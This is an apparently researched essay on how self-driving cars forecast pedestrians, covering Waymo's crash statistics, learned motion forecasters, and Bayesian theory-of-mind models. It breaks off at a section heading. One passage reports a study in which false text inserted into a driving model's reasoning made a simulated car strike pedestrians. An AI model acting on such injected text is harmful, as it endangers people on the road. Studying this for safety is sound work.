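Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the Waymo was probably speeding inside the 15 mph zone moments before the crash. That may be right, but the speed at the crash doesn't establish it, because a car accelerating at an ordinary 1.5 m/s² goes from 15 to 17 mph in a little over 4 m, and the Waymo had 12 m to do so.

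The margin rule for hidden pedestrians would have required a much lower speed than either limit. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², a car at 17 mph satisfies the rule only if a child takes at least one second to reach its path after she becomes visible. A child running at 3 m/s covers 3 m in that time, and the gap between a queue of cars and oncoming traffic is usually narrower. The Waymo therefore depended on children not running out between the cars.

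It could not see the girl, so it could not have estimated what she believed or had noticed. But a queue of cars outside a school at 8:30 in the morning probably contains children, some of whom want to cross the road. Any of the three approaches could have used that context to set a lower speed before anyone appeared.

Neither agency's published account contains a conclusion. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it released its preliminary findings. A Reuters report of 9 November 2026, published in Claims Journal as *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), mentions NHTSA's investigation but gives no outcome.

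When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing, drivers must stop too, because children may cross from where drivers can't see them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that Waymo cars stopped for buses and then set off again while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. Waymo updated its software, but the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another case in Austin in January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the update had worked, since most of the incidents came after Waymo said it was complete. A car can avoid this error without inferring what children believe or want, by staying stopped until the bus's signals stop.

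### Waymo's record with pedestrians

The attentive-driver model works one crash at a time. According to Waymo, it can't be used to calculate a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road. The company therefore compares its fleet with the average for all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or on the phone.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and seven of its crashes had injured a pedestrian. Waymo estimates that average drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, so its rate was 93% lower. Three months earlier, after 220.6 million miles, Waymo had had six such crashes, compared with an estimated 81 for average drivers.

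Chance could have considerably affected a count as small as seven. At 95% confidence, the count is consistent with a long-run average of about 3 to 14 crashes over that distance. If the benchmark of 93 were exact, that range would imply a reduction of 84% to 97%.

The benchmark is inexact because Waymo builds it from police records, which miss many crashes. Waymo raises it using an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 63 crashes and the reduction 89%. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Late-night driving is more dangerous than daytime driving, so a difference in hours could shift the result in either direction. However, only a very large error could account for a gap of this size.

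Waymo's pedestrian figures include any reported injury, so a bruise from a 6 mph collision counts the same as a death. Its serious-injury figures are also below the benchmark, by 95%, but they combine all road users.

The best check from outside Waymo is Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026), which compares federal reports of AV crashes with state records of police-reported crashes by human drivers. The main result, given in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), is that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people would normally report to the police. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* puts the rates per million miles at 1.28 for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The study used nearly 50 million miles of Waymo driving up to the end of 2024, less than a fifth of the company's own total.

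The advantage varied widely between cities, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to only 35% in San Francisco, according to Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). In *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, Lewinsky identifies Austin as the exception to the overall pattern. Waymo's own page shows a 90% reduction in San Francisco, its largest for injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures measure different things over different periods, and Streetsblog USA suggests that the 35% may reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes the police would have recorded. Counting injury crashes depends less on such judgements, and Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in them across the four cities, close to Waymo's current 82%.

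Reporting rules complicate this analysis. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the researchers had to discard about a quarter of the reported AV crashes because they were duplicates, had happened off public roads or were not really crashes. Waymo is also the only major operator that publishes its driverless mileage, so there is no comparable record for cars with different software.

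The 68% figure covers crashes of every type. For pedestrians, the evidence comes mainly from Waymo. Its journal paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, found a statistically significant reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians over 56.7 million miles, and the larger mileage total also suggests a reduction.

These results also support the industry coalition's side of the dispute over the 2020 study. Waymo's cars avoid far more than a third of crashes, even though human drivers sometimes run into them, so the cars must be avoiding many errors besides failures of perception.

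### Which part of the car deserves the credit

None of this shows which forecasting method keeps pedestrians safe, because Waymo's cars differ from the average driver in many ways at once. They have no human driver who could be drunk, asleep or looking at a phone, and they carry lidar. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies autonomous vehicles, told KQED that the cars also keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers. Any of these differences would reduce injuries to pedestrians even if the software forecast their movements no better than a person does.

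Waymo also combines a learned forecast with a separate check on the car's own trajectory. If the car avoids a crash by slowing for a pedestrian who then steps out, the event does not appear in crash statistics, so they can't show whether the car slowed because of a learned pattern, a cautious rule or an estimate that she had not seen the car.

In principle, Waymo could separate these explanations by running two versions of its software on the road, the current one and one with better forecasts. Crashes that injure pedestrians now happen about once every 39 million miles. If better forecasts halved that rate, each version would have to drive about 1.8 billion miles to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. That is more than six times the distance the whole fleet had driven by June 2026, and Waymo would have to leave both versions unchanged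 throughout.

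## The case for learning from recorded traffic

A pedestrian's beliefs and desires matter to a self-driving car only because they affect where she goes. Training a model on recordings to forecast movement teaches it to use cues that improve the forecast, such as a turned head, a phone or a bus at the stop. If people who have noticed the car move differently from people who haven't, and the data contains cues that separate the two groups, the model can learn the difference without anyone specifying it.

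Some made-up numbers show how strong this argument is. Suppose that 80% of the pedestrians who stand at a kerb in a certain way have noticed the approaching car, and that 2% of them step out anyway, compared with 40% of those who have not noticed it. Software that infers beliefs would estimate the chance that a pedestrian is aware of the car and then average over the two cases: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 9.6%. A model trained on thousands of similar scenes would learn directly that 9.6% of these people step out. In general, for a movement *y*, an observed scene *x* and a mental state *z*,

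*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

where the sum runs over all the possible mental states. A model that has learned the left-hand side accurately gains nothing from calculating the right-hand side.

The argument holds only if the cues reach the model, the recordings contain enough similar scenes, and the people the car meets behave like the people in the recordings.

### Inside a motion forecaster

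Waymo researchers describe a modern forecaster in detail in a paper by Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. It works in four steps:

1. The model receives five seconds of history for each nearby road user, consisting of position, heading, velocity and the size of a box drawn around them. It also receives the road layout as line segments and the recent state of the traffic lights.
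2. An encoder combines these inputs. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, so its description of a pedestrian can take account of the car approaching her and the light that the car faces.
3. A decoder forecasts the next 11 seconds for eight road users together. Every half-second it picks a small movement for each of them from a fixed list, much as a language model picks the next word. Each choice depends on what all eight have done so far, so a forecast in which a car slows can continue with a pedestrian crossing.
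4. The decoder runs 64 times with different random choices, and the software groups the results into 12 candidate trajectories with probabilities. If six of the 64 runs have the pedestrian crossing, she has roughly a 9% chance of crossing.

The training loss, called cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the movement that came next. If the model gave the pedestrian's next movement a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.3, and at 50% it is 0.7. Training reduces the average loss over as many as 541 million examples, and the calculation doesn't include people's reasons for moving.

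This forecaster only partly meets the first condition, because its boxes leave out where a pedestrian is looking and what she is holding. Other forecasters receive more information, such as body pose or Zoox's layer for people holding phones, and a system that uses camera images directly could in principle use anything visible. Results from box-based models may therefore understate what learning can achieve.

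### Scoring a forecast

Displacement error is the distance between the forecast position and the actual one at the same moment. The average displacement error is its mean over the forecast, and the final displacement error is its value at the end. Because a forecaster produces several trajectories, researchers usually score only the one closest to what happened. The miss rate is the share of road users for whom no forecast trajectory ends within a set distance of their actual position.

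Suppose a pedestrian walks straight off the kerb at 1.4 m/s. The model had given a 90% chance that she would wait and a 10% chance that she would cross at 1 m/s:

| Time | Actual distance from kerb | Error if forecast to wait (90%) | Error if forecast to cross (10%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 s | 1.4 m | 1.4 m | 0.4 m |
| 2 s | 2.8 m | 2.8 m | 0.8 m |
| 3 s | 4.2 m | 4.2 m | 1.2 m |
| Average displacement error | | 2.8 m | 0.8 m |

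The model's score is 0.8 m, its final displacement error is 1.2 m, and the forecast does not count as a miss at a 2 m threshold. These results would be the same whether the model had given crossing a 90% chance or a 1% chance, although the planner would react very differently. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore also report an average weighted by probability, which is 2.6 m here and would be 1.0 m if the two probabilities were swapped.

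### What more data achieves

Two earlier Waymo designs led to this forecaster. Wayformer (2022) showed that a single transformer could process tracks, maps and signals together, though it forecast each road user separately. MotionLM (2023) treated movement as a sequence of word-like tokens, which made it natural to forecast several road users jointly.

Baniodeh and colleagues then tested what happens when such a model grows. They trained 84 versions, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on data from 447,000 hours of human driving. The loss fell predictably as computing power *C* increased, following a curve of the form

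*L* = *aC*ᵇ + *L*∞

where *b* is negative and *L*∞ is a floor that more computing power would not remove. With ten times the computing power, the best choice was a model about 4.3 times larger trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best forecasters were also about 50 times smaller than the best language models trained with the same computing power. The researchers suspect that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a great deal of it to learn the less common manoeuvres.

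The floor may reflect how unpredictable people are, in which case inferring beliefs from the same inputs would not lower it. Baniodeh and colleagues' leading explanations are limited data, overlapping examples and the basic inputs. If the inputs are a cause, richer ones might help any method, whether or not it infers beliefs.

Several earlier studies found that better forecasts often fail to produce better driving. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore adapted their models to drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time, among road users who were either replayed from recordings or controlled by another learned model. Larger models failed less often, but a failure could be either a collision or making much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from fewer collisions.

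### Cars that plan without a separate forecast

An end-to-end system can turn sensor data directly into the car's own trajectory without outputting a prediction of what other road users will do. Vision-language-action models are a recent version of this approach, built on models that handle both images and text. Nvidia's Alpamayo, for example, takes camera images, generates a sentence explaining what the car should do and then produces a trajectory.

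Such a system may still form forecasts internally. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked for these forecasts in three small driving models. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity, where another vehicle would be one to four seconds later. The classifier did better with this activity than with the raw inputs. In the model that imitated human drivers, the classifier's advantage grew with training data up to about 10,000 scenes. When the researchers altered the internal forecast, the car's planned path changed in 113 of 181 cases, so the models were using these forecasts to plan.

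The same study found that before collisions, the signal for the other vehicle became clear only in the last second, which is too late to stop from 30 mph. Jeon and colleagues studied vehicles, so their results don't show whether such models form similar forecasts of pedestrians.

Waymo has moved some way in this direction. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the company replaced many specialised modules with a few large models, letting "the data, rather than brittle human priors, determine what is relevant". But Waymo rejects systems that go straight from pixels to steering, because it is hard to see how they reach a decision. Its own model still produces an explicit list of objects, and a separate layer checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026),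 Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai argued that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems is risky because even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, though it is also consistent with how the company builds its own cars.

Waymo's model also includes a component trained with Google's Gemini, which adds knowledge from outside driving. For example, Waymo says this component can prompt the car to turn round when a vehicle is burning beside a physically clear lane. Such general knowledge strengthens the case for learning, because a model may have picked up the link between ice cream vans and excited children from text, even if its driving data contains no such scene. However, Waymo considers models like Gemini too slow for real-time control and runs them alongside a faster network. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026)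 had four general-purpose models drive a real Toyota round a cone course in a car park at no more than 3.5 m/s. Only one finished, and acting on out-of-date images was a common cause of failure.

### Rare behaviour

Baniodeh and colleagues' recordings cover 5.6 million miles. Waymo's benchmark for average drivers implies about one crash that injures a pedestrian every 2.9 million miles, so 5.6 million miles of ordinary driving would include about two. People step out suddenly much more often than they are injured, and the recordings also show how people behave around other cars. Even so, the recordings give a model very few examples of children running out from between parked cars.

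Predicting rare movements better barely reduces a model's training loss. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 steps out without looking, and a better model raises the predicted probability of that movement from 0.1% to 10%. The loss for that person falls by 4.6, but the average over all 10,000 falls by only 0.00046. Forecasting ordinary walking very slightly better would reduce the average loss just as much.

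One answer is to collect more data. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's fleet had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, about 48 times the distance in the scaling study's recordings. Another is to show the model rare scenes more often. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 30,000 hours of driving in which increasing the share of unusual scenarios significantly improved performance. Developers need to correct for this repetition, because if they show the model each unexpected step into the road 100 times, it will learn that about one pedestrian in 100 does this, and the car will brake for people who are only waiting.

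Simulation can produce scenes that rarely occur. Waymo (2026) describes a generative model that takes real events, such as a vehicle driving towards the car on the wrong side of the road, and continues them with artificial camera and lidar data. Simulating people accurately is harder. If the simulator learned how pedestrians behave from the same recordings, it will be least reliable for the behaviour those recordings lack. Engineers can instead script a pedestrian who hasn't noticed the car, but then they have to decide how such a person moves. The model then depends on an assumption about beliefs again, this time through its training data.

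### Reacting to the wrong road users

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether forecasting models rely on the right information. Five people watched each recorded scene and marked every road user who might have influenced the driver of the recording car. Anyone marked by at least one of them counted as relevant, on average 13% of road users. The researchers then deleted everyone else and ran the models again. Since the deleted road users had no influence on the driver, the forecast of the car's path should have stayed the same.

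Deleting irrelevant road users from a scene often changed the forecast. The displacement error rose or fell by an average of 25–38% of its original value, depending on the model. Simply averaging the errors hides most of this change, because increases and decreases cancel out. For MultiPath++, the average error rose only from 0.376 m to 0.395 m, because the deletions improved the forecast in 43% of scenes. The error changed by 10 cm or less in most scenes, but by several metres in a few. In some of the worst cases, the model seemed to have been using other vehicles to work out where the road went, even though it had a map.

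Newer forecasters do better but still have the problem. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, repeated the deletion test on two of them and found average changes of 13% and 17%. They also trained five copies of another forecaster on the same data with different random starting points. Agreement between the copies on which neighbours helped the forecast was only slightly better than chance. A developer who confirms that one copy responds to the right people therefore can't assume that another copy will.

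Retraining helps somewhat. Roelofs and colleagues found that more training data made forecasts less sensitive to irrelevant road users, as did randomly deleting stationary ones during training. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) describes a forecaster that learns which road users influence one another and loses less accuracy in the deletion test. But *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) found that this sensitivity remains when test scenes differ from training scenes. The researchers kept the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users out of training, deleted those road users and tested five models on the edited scenes. Average displacement error was 24% higher than on familiar scenes, compared with 0.4% when they chose the test scenes at random.

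These experiments show that forecasters learn some correlations unrelated to why people move, but they don't show that forecasts of pedestrians are unsafe. The labels in the original test cover only influences on the recording car, and a change in displacement error doesn't necessarily mean a collision.

### People who are not paying attention

The most direct objection is that a model trained on recorded traffic could fail for people who behave differently from those in the recordings. Most pedestrians at a kerb have seen the approaching car and wait for it. A model could learn that people at kerbs wait when a car is close, which would be accurate on average but fail for someone who hasn't seen the car.

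In the kerb example, the trained model forecasts a 9.6% chance of stepping out because 80% of the people in its data had noticed the car. If the car moves to a city where only half of them notice, perhaps because more people wear headphones, the true chance becomes 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21%. The model will keep forecasting 9.6% until it is retrained. Software with a separate estimate of awareness would need to update only that estimate, because people who haven't noticed the car behave as they did before.

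This advantage disappears if the headphones are visible to the model and common enough in the training data, because the forecast would then rise for the people wearing them. It also disappears if the cue becomes misleading. Someone facing the road may be reading a message on smart glasses, and software that infers awareness from head direction would make the same mistake as a forecaster that learned to rely on that cue. Separating awareness from movement helps most when the car can still tell who has noticed it but the proportion of people who notice has changed. The deletion tests don't show how often that happens, because they change which road users are present without changing anyone's attention.

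### Whether the stated reasons control the car

A driving model that learns from recordings can also write out its reasoning. For example, it could write that a pedestrian has not seen the car and then slow down, so it might seem to combine both approaches. That text is evidence about the car's behaviour only if it affects the trajectory. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, warns that the text may instead justify a decision after the fact.

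In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) tested whether models' written reasoning affects their driving by replacing it with other text. A model called ORION usually wrote reasons that matched its driving, but the meaning of those reasons had little effect on how it drove. Inserting a passage it had written while braking shortened its planned path by an average of 0.44 m. Shuffling the same words into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 m, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 m.

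Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of inserted text. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a pedestrian while the road was empty, the car braked and travelled 15 m less than normal in about six seconds. They then placed obstacles in the simulation and inserted text saying that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian standing near the kerb in all four trials and one standing in the middle of the lane in three of four. Without the false text, it had always stopped. It still stopped for a car blocking the lane when the text said the road was clear. The simulator looked unlike Alpamayo's training data, which probably made the model rely more on the text than it would on real roads.

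A later study supports that interpretation. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four models, including ORION and Alpamayo 1.5, on recorded driving scenes. They reversed decisions or swapped in reasons from other scenes, then subtracted the change caused by a harmless paraphrase. The remaining change was small compared with the effect of blanking the cameras. But blanking the cameras removes most of a car's information, so Alpamayo's text may still have some effect in ordinary driving.

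Answering questions about a scene correctly doesn't guarantee good driving either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on what was influencing the car and what would change if, for example, a pedestrian waiting by a crosswalk stepped into it. The best model got 70.6% right and four did worse than chance. A model's score on these questions was unrelated to how accurately it adjusted the car's path in the changed scenes.

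Nguyen and colleagues point out that closer coupling between the text and the car's control has a drawback as well as a benefit. An investigator can learn little about why a car failed to stop from a log of text that did not control it, but if the text does control the car, a false sentence about a pedestrian can cause a crash.

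## The case for inferring beliefs and desires

A driving model can write "the pedestrian has not seen the car" without that sentence affecting how the car drives. Inverse planning avoids this problem because it predicts the pedestrian's behaviour from an estimate of what she knows and wants, so a change in the estimate changes the prediction.

Cognitive scientists developed the method, called Bayesian theory of mind, to explain how people understand one another. They first describe how someone with particular beliefs and desires would act. They then use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given evidence, to infer a person's beliefs and desires from their actions.

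### How beliefs and desires lead to actions

The description of how someone acts is usually a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of a person who has to make decisions without seeing everything that matters. For a pedestrian on her way to a bakery, it has these parts:

- **State:** where she is and where the cars are, including any she cannot see.
- **Actions:** walking on, waiting or looking round.
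- **Transitions:** how each action changes the state.
- **Observations:** what she can see from each position.
- **Rewards:** the value of reaching the bakery, minus a small cost for each step and a very large cost for being hit.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier.

A belief in this model is a set of probabilities, one for each way the world might be. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, assumed that people update these probabilities sensibly after each observation:

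*b*ₜ(*y*) ∝ *p*(*o*ₜ | *x*ₜ, *y*) × *b*ₜ₋₁(*y*)

Here *y* is one way the world might be, *x* is the person's position, *o* is what she sees and *b* is her belief. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results must be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the pedestrian thinks there is a 30% chance that a car is coming. She looks and sees no car, but a parked van blocks part of her view, so she would miss a coming car one time in five. Her estimate falls to 0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1), or about 8%. If a car is coming from behind the van, she is about 92% sure that there isn't one, even though she reasoned correctly from what she saw.

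She then chooses the plan with the highest expected reward, given her beliefs. Being hit is so bad that 8% might be enough to make her look again. The model can represent this because looking is one of her possible actions.

### Allowing for mistakes

People do not always choose the best plan, so most models use a rule called noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality. The probability that someone takes action *a* is

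*p*(*a*) = exp(*βU*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*βU*(*a*′))

where *U*(*a*) is the reward she expects from the action, the sum runs over everything she could do, and *β* is the rationality parameter. Suppose crossing is worth one unit more to her than waiting if she believes the road is clear, and one unit less if she believes a car is coming:

| *β* | Chance of crossing if she believes the road is clear | Chance of crossing if she believes a car is coming |
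| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |

At *β* = 0 the pedestrian acts at random, and at high *β* she almost always does what is best according to her own beliefs. Those beliefs can be false, so a highly rational pedestrian who has not seen the car is the most likely to walk in front of it. A developer who lowers *β* to allow for human error therefore lowers the predicted risk from this pedestrian.

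Some roboticists instead interpret *β* as the robot's confidence in its own model of a person, as in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018). If the robot predicts that someone will walk straight to a door and she veers off, its estimate of *β* falls. Its forecast then spreads over more possible paths, and the robot gives her more room.

### Working backwards from a walk to the kerb

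Inverse planning combines this account of behaviour with Bayes' rule:

*p*(belief, desire | actions) ∝ *p*(actions | belief, desire) × *p*(belief, desire)

The last term is the prior, the probability of each combination of belief and desire before the person did anything. The term before it comes from the planning model and is the probability that someone with those beliefs and desires would act as the person did. The result is the posterior, the updated probability of each combination.

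The numbers in this example are invented. A pedestrian is walking towards the kerb. The software starts by assuming a 70% chance that she has seen the car and a 60% chance that she wants to cross, and treats the two as independent. If she wants to cross and has seen the car, there is a 20% chance that she would walk up to the kerb without slowing. If she wants to cross and has not seen the car, the chance is 90%. If she does not want to cross, the chance is 10% whether or not she has seen the car.

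A pedestrian walks up to the kerb without slowing, then glances toward the car. Someone who has seen the car glances toward it 80% of the time, and someone who has not does so 10% of the time, perhaps while looking at something behind it.

| State of mind | At first | After she walks up without slowing | After the glance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has seen the car, wants to cross | 42% | 29% | 63% |
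| Has not seen it, wants to cross | 18% | 57% | 15% |
| Has seen it, does not want to cross | 28% | 10% | 21% |
| Has not seen it, does not want to cross | 12% | 4% | 1% |

To get the 57%, the software multiplies 0.18 by 0.9, which gives 0.162, and divides by the total for all four rows, 0.286.

Suppose that people who want to cross step out 10% of the time if they have seen the car and 95% of the time if they have not, and that nobody else steps out. After she approaches the kerb, the probability that she steps out is 0.29 × 0.1 + 0.57 × 0.95, or 57%. After the glance it is 21%, almost the same as before she approached.

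The answer depends heavily on the planning model. If people who have seen a car often walk briskly up to the kerb and stop there, the 20% might be 50%. The chance that she wants to cross and has not seen the car would then be 39% after the walk, not 57%. The example also assumes that the car can detect a glance and correctly weigh it as evidence.

### Testing the model against human judgement

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people draw the conclusions that this method predicts. Participants watched animations of a hungry student walking round a simple map. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) shared two parking spots, one of which was hidden behind a building.

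In one scenario, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that the student liked Mexican food best and had wrongly expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. No Mexican truck appears in the scene, so a method that limits possible goals to the objects present cannot infer this preference.

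In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 people saw only the student's path and had to work out where three hidden food carts were. The researchers compared the full model with two versions that each lacked one component, and with a formula that used only cues from the student's movement. The figures are correlations with the participants' average judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match:

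| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of hidden carts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student always knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The movement formula did as well as the full model on beliefs, but its predictions mostly fell into two clusters with little variation within each. It also needed 10 adjustable weights for the first experiment and a new set of 48 for the second, while the full model used the same principles for both.

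The experiments tested how well a model matched people's guesses about an animated character whose path the researchers had designed, not whether it could predict what a real person does next. Cuzzolin and colleagues, who argue for giving self-driving cars a theory of mind, cite this work as evidence that such models predict more accurately than pattern recognition, but the results do not show this. Baker and colleagues accept that people may judge others as if they were rational even when they are not.

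The paper also left out five scenarios in which no sensible combination of beliefs and desires could explain the path. An autonomous car can't leave out pedestrians whose behaviour makes no sense. The first experiment has the same number of participants and scenarios as the 2011 study, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence.

### Why a car might use it

The strongest argument for the method is that false beliefs lead to predictable behaviour. A pedestrian who wrongly thinks the road is empty will act as sensible people do on an empty road, so the car can forecast her behaviour even if its data include few similar cases. The car often has good evidence about what she could have seen, because it records its own past positions and the objects that stood between them.

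Suppose a van blocked the pedestrian's view of the car until a moment ago, so the software puts the chance that she has seen it at 20% instead of 70%. If every other number in the kerb example stays the same, the risk after she walks up without slowing rises from 57% to 83%. The same calculation works for any van on any street. A model trained only on recordings would need enough similar scenes to learn how blocked views affect people.

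A simulated test gives this argument some support. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians who walked between 24 destinations, some of which they wrongly believed to be closed. They trained a neural network to estimate each pedestrian's beliefs and preferences, then predict the destination from those estimates and the path so far. On combinations of false beliefs absent from its training, the network predicted the right destination 34% of the time when the pedestrian was halfway along the path. A similar network, trained on the same beliefs and preferences but able to predict the destination without using its estimates of them, was right 28% of the time. The test favoured the first network, because the simulator generated behaviour from beliefs and desires in the way that network's design assumes.

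Separate estimates of belief and desire also let a planner predict how the risk would change if a belief changed. In the kerb example, the risk is 57% after the pedestrian walks up without slowing. If the car made sure she had seen it, perhaps by sounding its horn, the risk would fall to about 9%, because there is an 86% chance that she wants to cross and only 10% of people who want to cross step out in front of a car they have seen. If she had already seen the car and meant to cross anyway, the horn would achieve little and the car would have to brake, but a forecast of 57% alone does not distinguish this situation from the first.

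Engineers can inspect the same estimates after a crash or near miss. For example, they might find in the log that the software inferred a pedestrian had seen the car because it misclassified a turn of her head as a glance, which gives them a specific error to fix.

### A formal definition

Software that estimates whether one pedestrian has seen one car does only a small part of what people do when they think about other minds. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, proposes a general definition with two stages:

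*m* = *f*(*A*), *o* = *m*(*e*)

The learning process *f* takes a class *A* of people or machines, such as adult pedestrians, and produces a model *m* of how they think. That model takes the surroundings *e* and produces a set of "insights" *o*, which could include what someone intends, what she will probably do next or how she feels. Both *f* and *m* can change as the machine gains experience.

Cuzzolin adds eight principles drawn from psychology, neuroscience and AI research. Among other things, the machine should keep learning, use its own way of thinking as a starting point for understanding strangers, look for evidence that would resolve ambiguity, and represent its uncertainty. Most Bayesian models represent uncertainty well, but few learn continually.

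The principles matter more than the equations. A person's next action counts as an insight, so an ordinary motion forecaster trained on recordings of pedestrians would fit the equations without representing anyone's beliefs.

Cuzzolin sees rare situations as one of the main reasons to give machines a theory of mind, but does not explain how it would help if the machine has to learn that theory from the same limited experience. Inverse planning partly addresses this problem because engineers supply the theory, assuming that people see what is in front of them, update their beliefs sensibly and choose well. The accuracy of forecasts in unfamiliar places then depends on how well those assumptions hold.

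### When people are not rational

Under noisy rationality, mistakes are random, so making one does not make a person more likely to repeat it. But many real mistakes are habits. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) gives the example of someone choosing between two routes. A noisily rational model with fixed rewards will predict the better route with the same confidence on the fifth day, whatever the person did on the first four.

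The rule's predictions also depend on how engineers list the options, as *LESS is More* (2020) points out. Suppose a pedestrian finds waiting and crossing equally attractive, so each has a probability of 50%. If the software lists three nearly identical paths across the road instead of one, the probability of crossing rises to 75%, though her preferences haven't changed.

Limited attention is a harder problem, because it can look like a strange preference. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tended not to notice ice and drove over two patches of it. They then applied inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that infers what people value from their actions, usually assuming they know the whole situation. It could explain the driver's path only by assigning a reward to driving on ice.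 The resulting model of the driver was erratic, sometimes failed to reach the destination and mostly avoided the second patch, which the original driver had driven over about as often as the first.

Banerjee and colleagues estimated what each driver tends to overlook. Their method worked for simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings, but it needed at least 12 minutes of driving from each driver. A car usually has a pedestrian in view for only a few seconds, so it would have to rely on what people in general tend to overlook.

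Inattention is also a problem for the planning model. In Baker and colleagues' 2017 version, a person notices everything in her line of sight. Their 2011 version included a small chance that she would miss something in plain view, which a model of pedestrians would need.

### Many explanations for one action

Even a perfectly rational person's beliefs and desires can be hard to infer, because different combinations can lead to the same action. The 2011 paper gives the example of Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book so badly that he went anyway. If he is carrying a book that is due back the next day, he may have known it was closed and come to use the drop box.

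*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) separates what a person wants from their planner, the process that turns wants into actions, including any biases. It proves that for any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour from those wants. A woman walking to a bakery could be a competent planner who wants bread, or she could want to avoid bread and always do the opposite of what would achieve that. No amount of observation can distinguish these explanations, and preferring the simpler one doesn't help, because the two are about equally simple.

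Cuzzolin and colleagues use this proof to argue that a machine cannot acquire a theory of mind from data alone. Inverse planning faces the same problem, and avoids it only by assuming in advance that people are roughly rational. The problem is less worrying for a car, because almost nobody wants to be hit and both explanations of the woman's walk predict that she will keep going to the bakery. But two explanations that fit everything the car has observed can still lead to different forecasts in a new situation, which is where inverse planning is supposed to be most useful.

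In practice, engineers are more likely to leave out a pedestrian's goal than to reverse it, for example by assuming that someone who wants bread is avoiding it. The software can only choose among the goals on its list, which may not include the friend's parked car that a pedestrian is heading for. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) warns that a wrongly specified goal can lead to wrong and overconfident forecasts.

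### The cost of considering every state of mind

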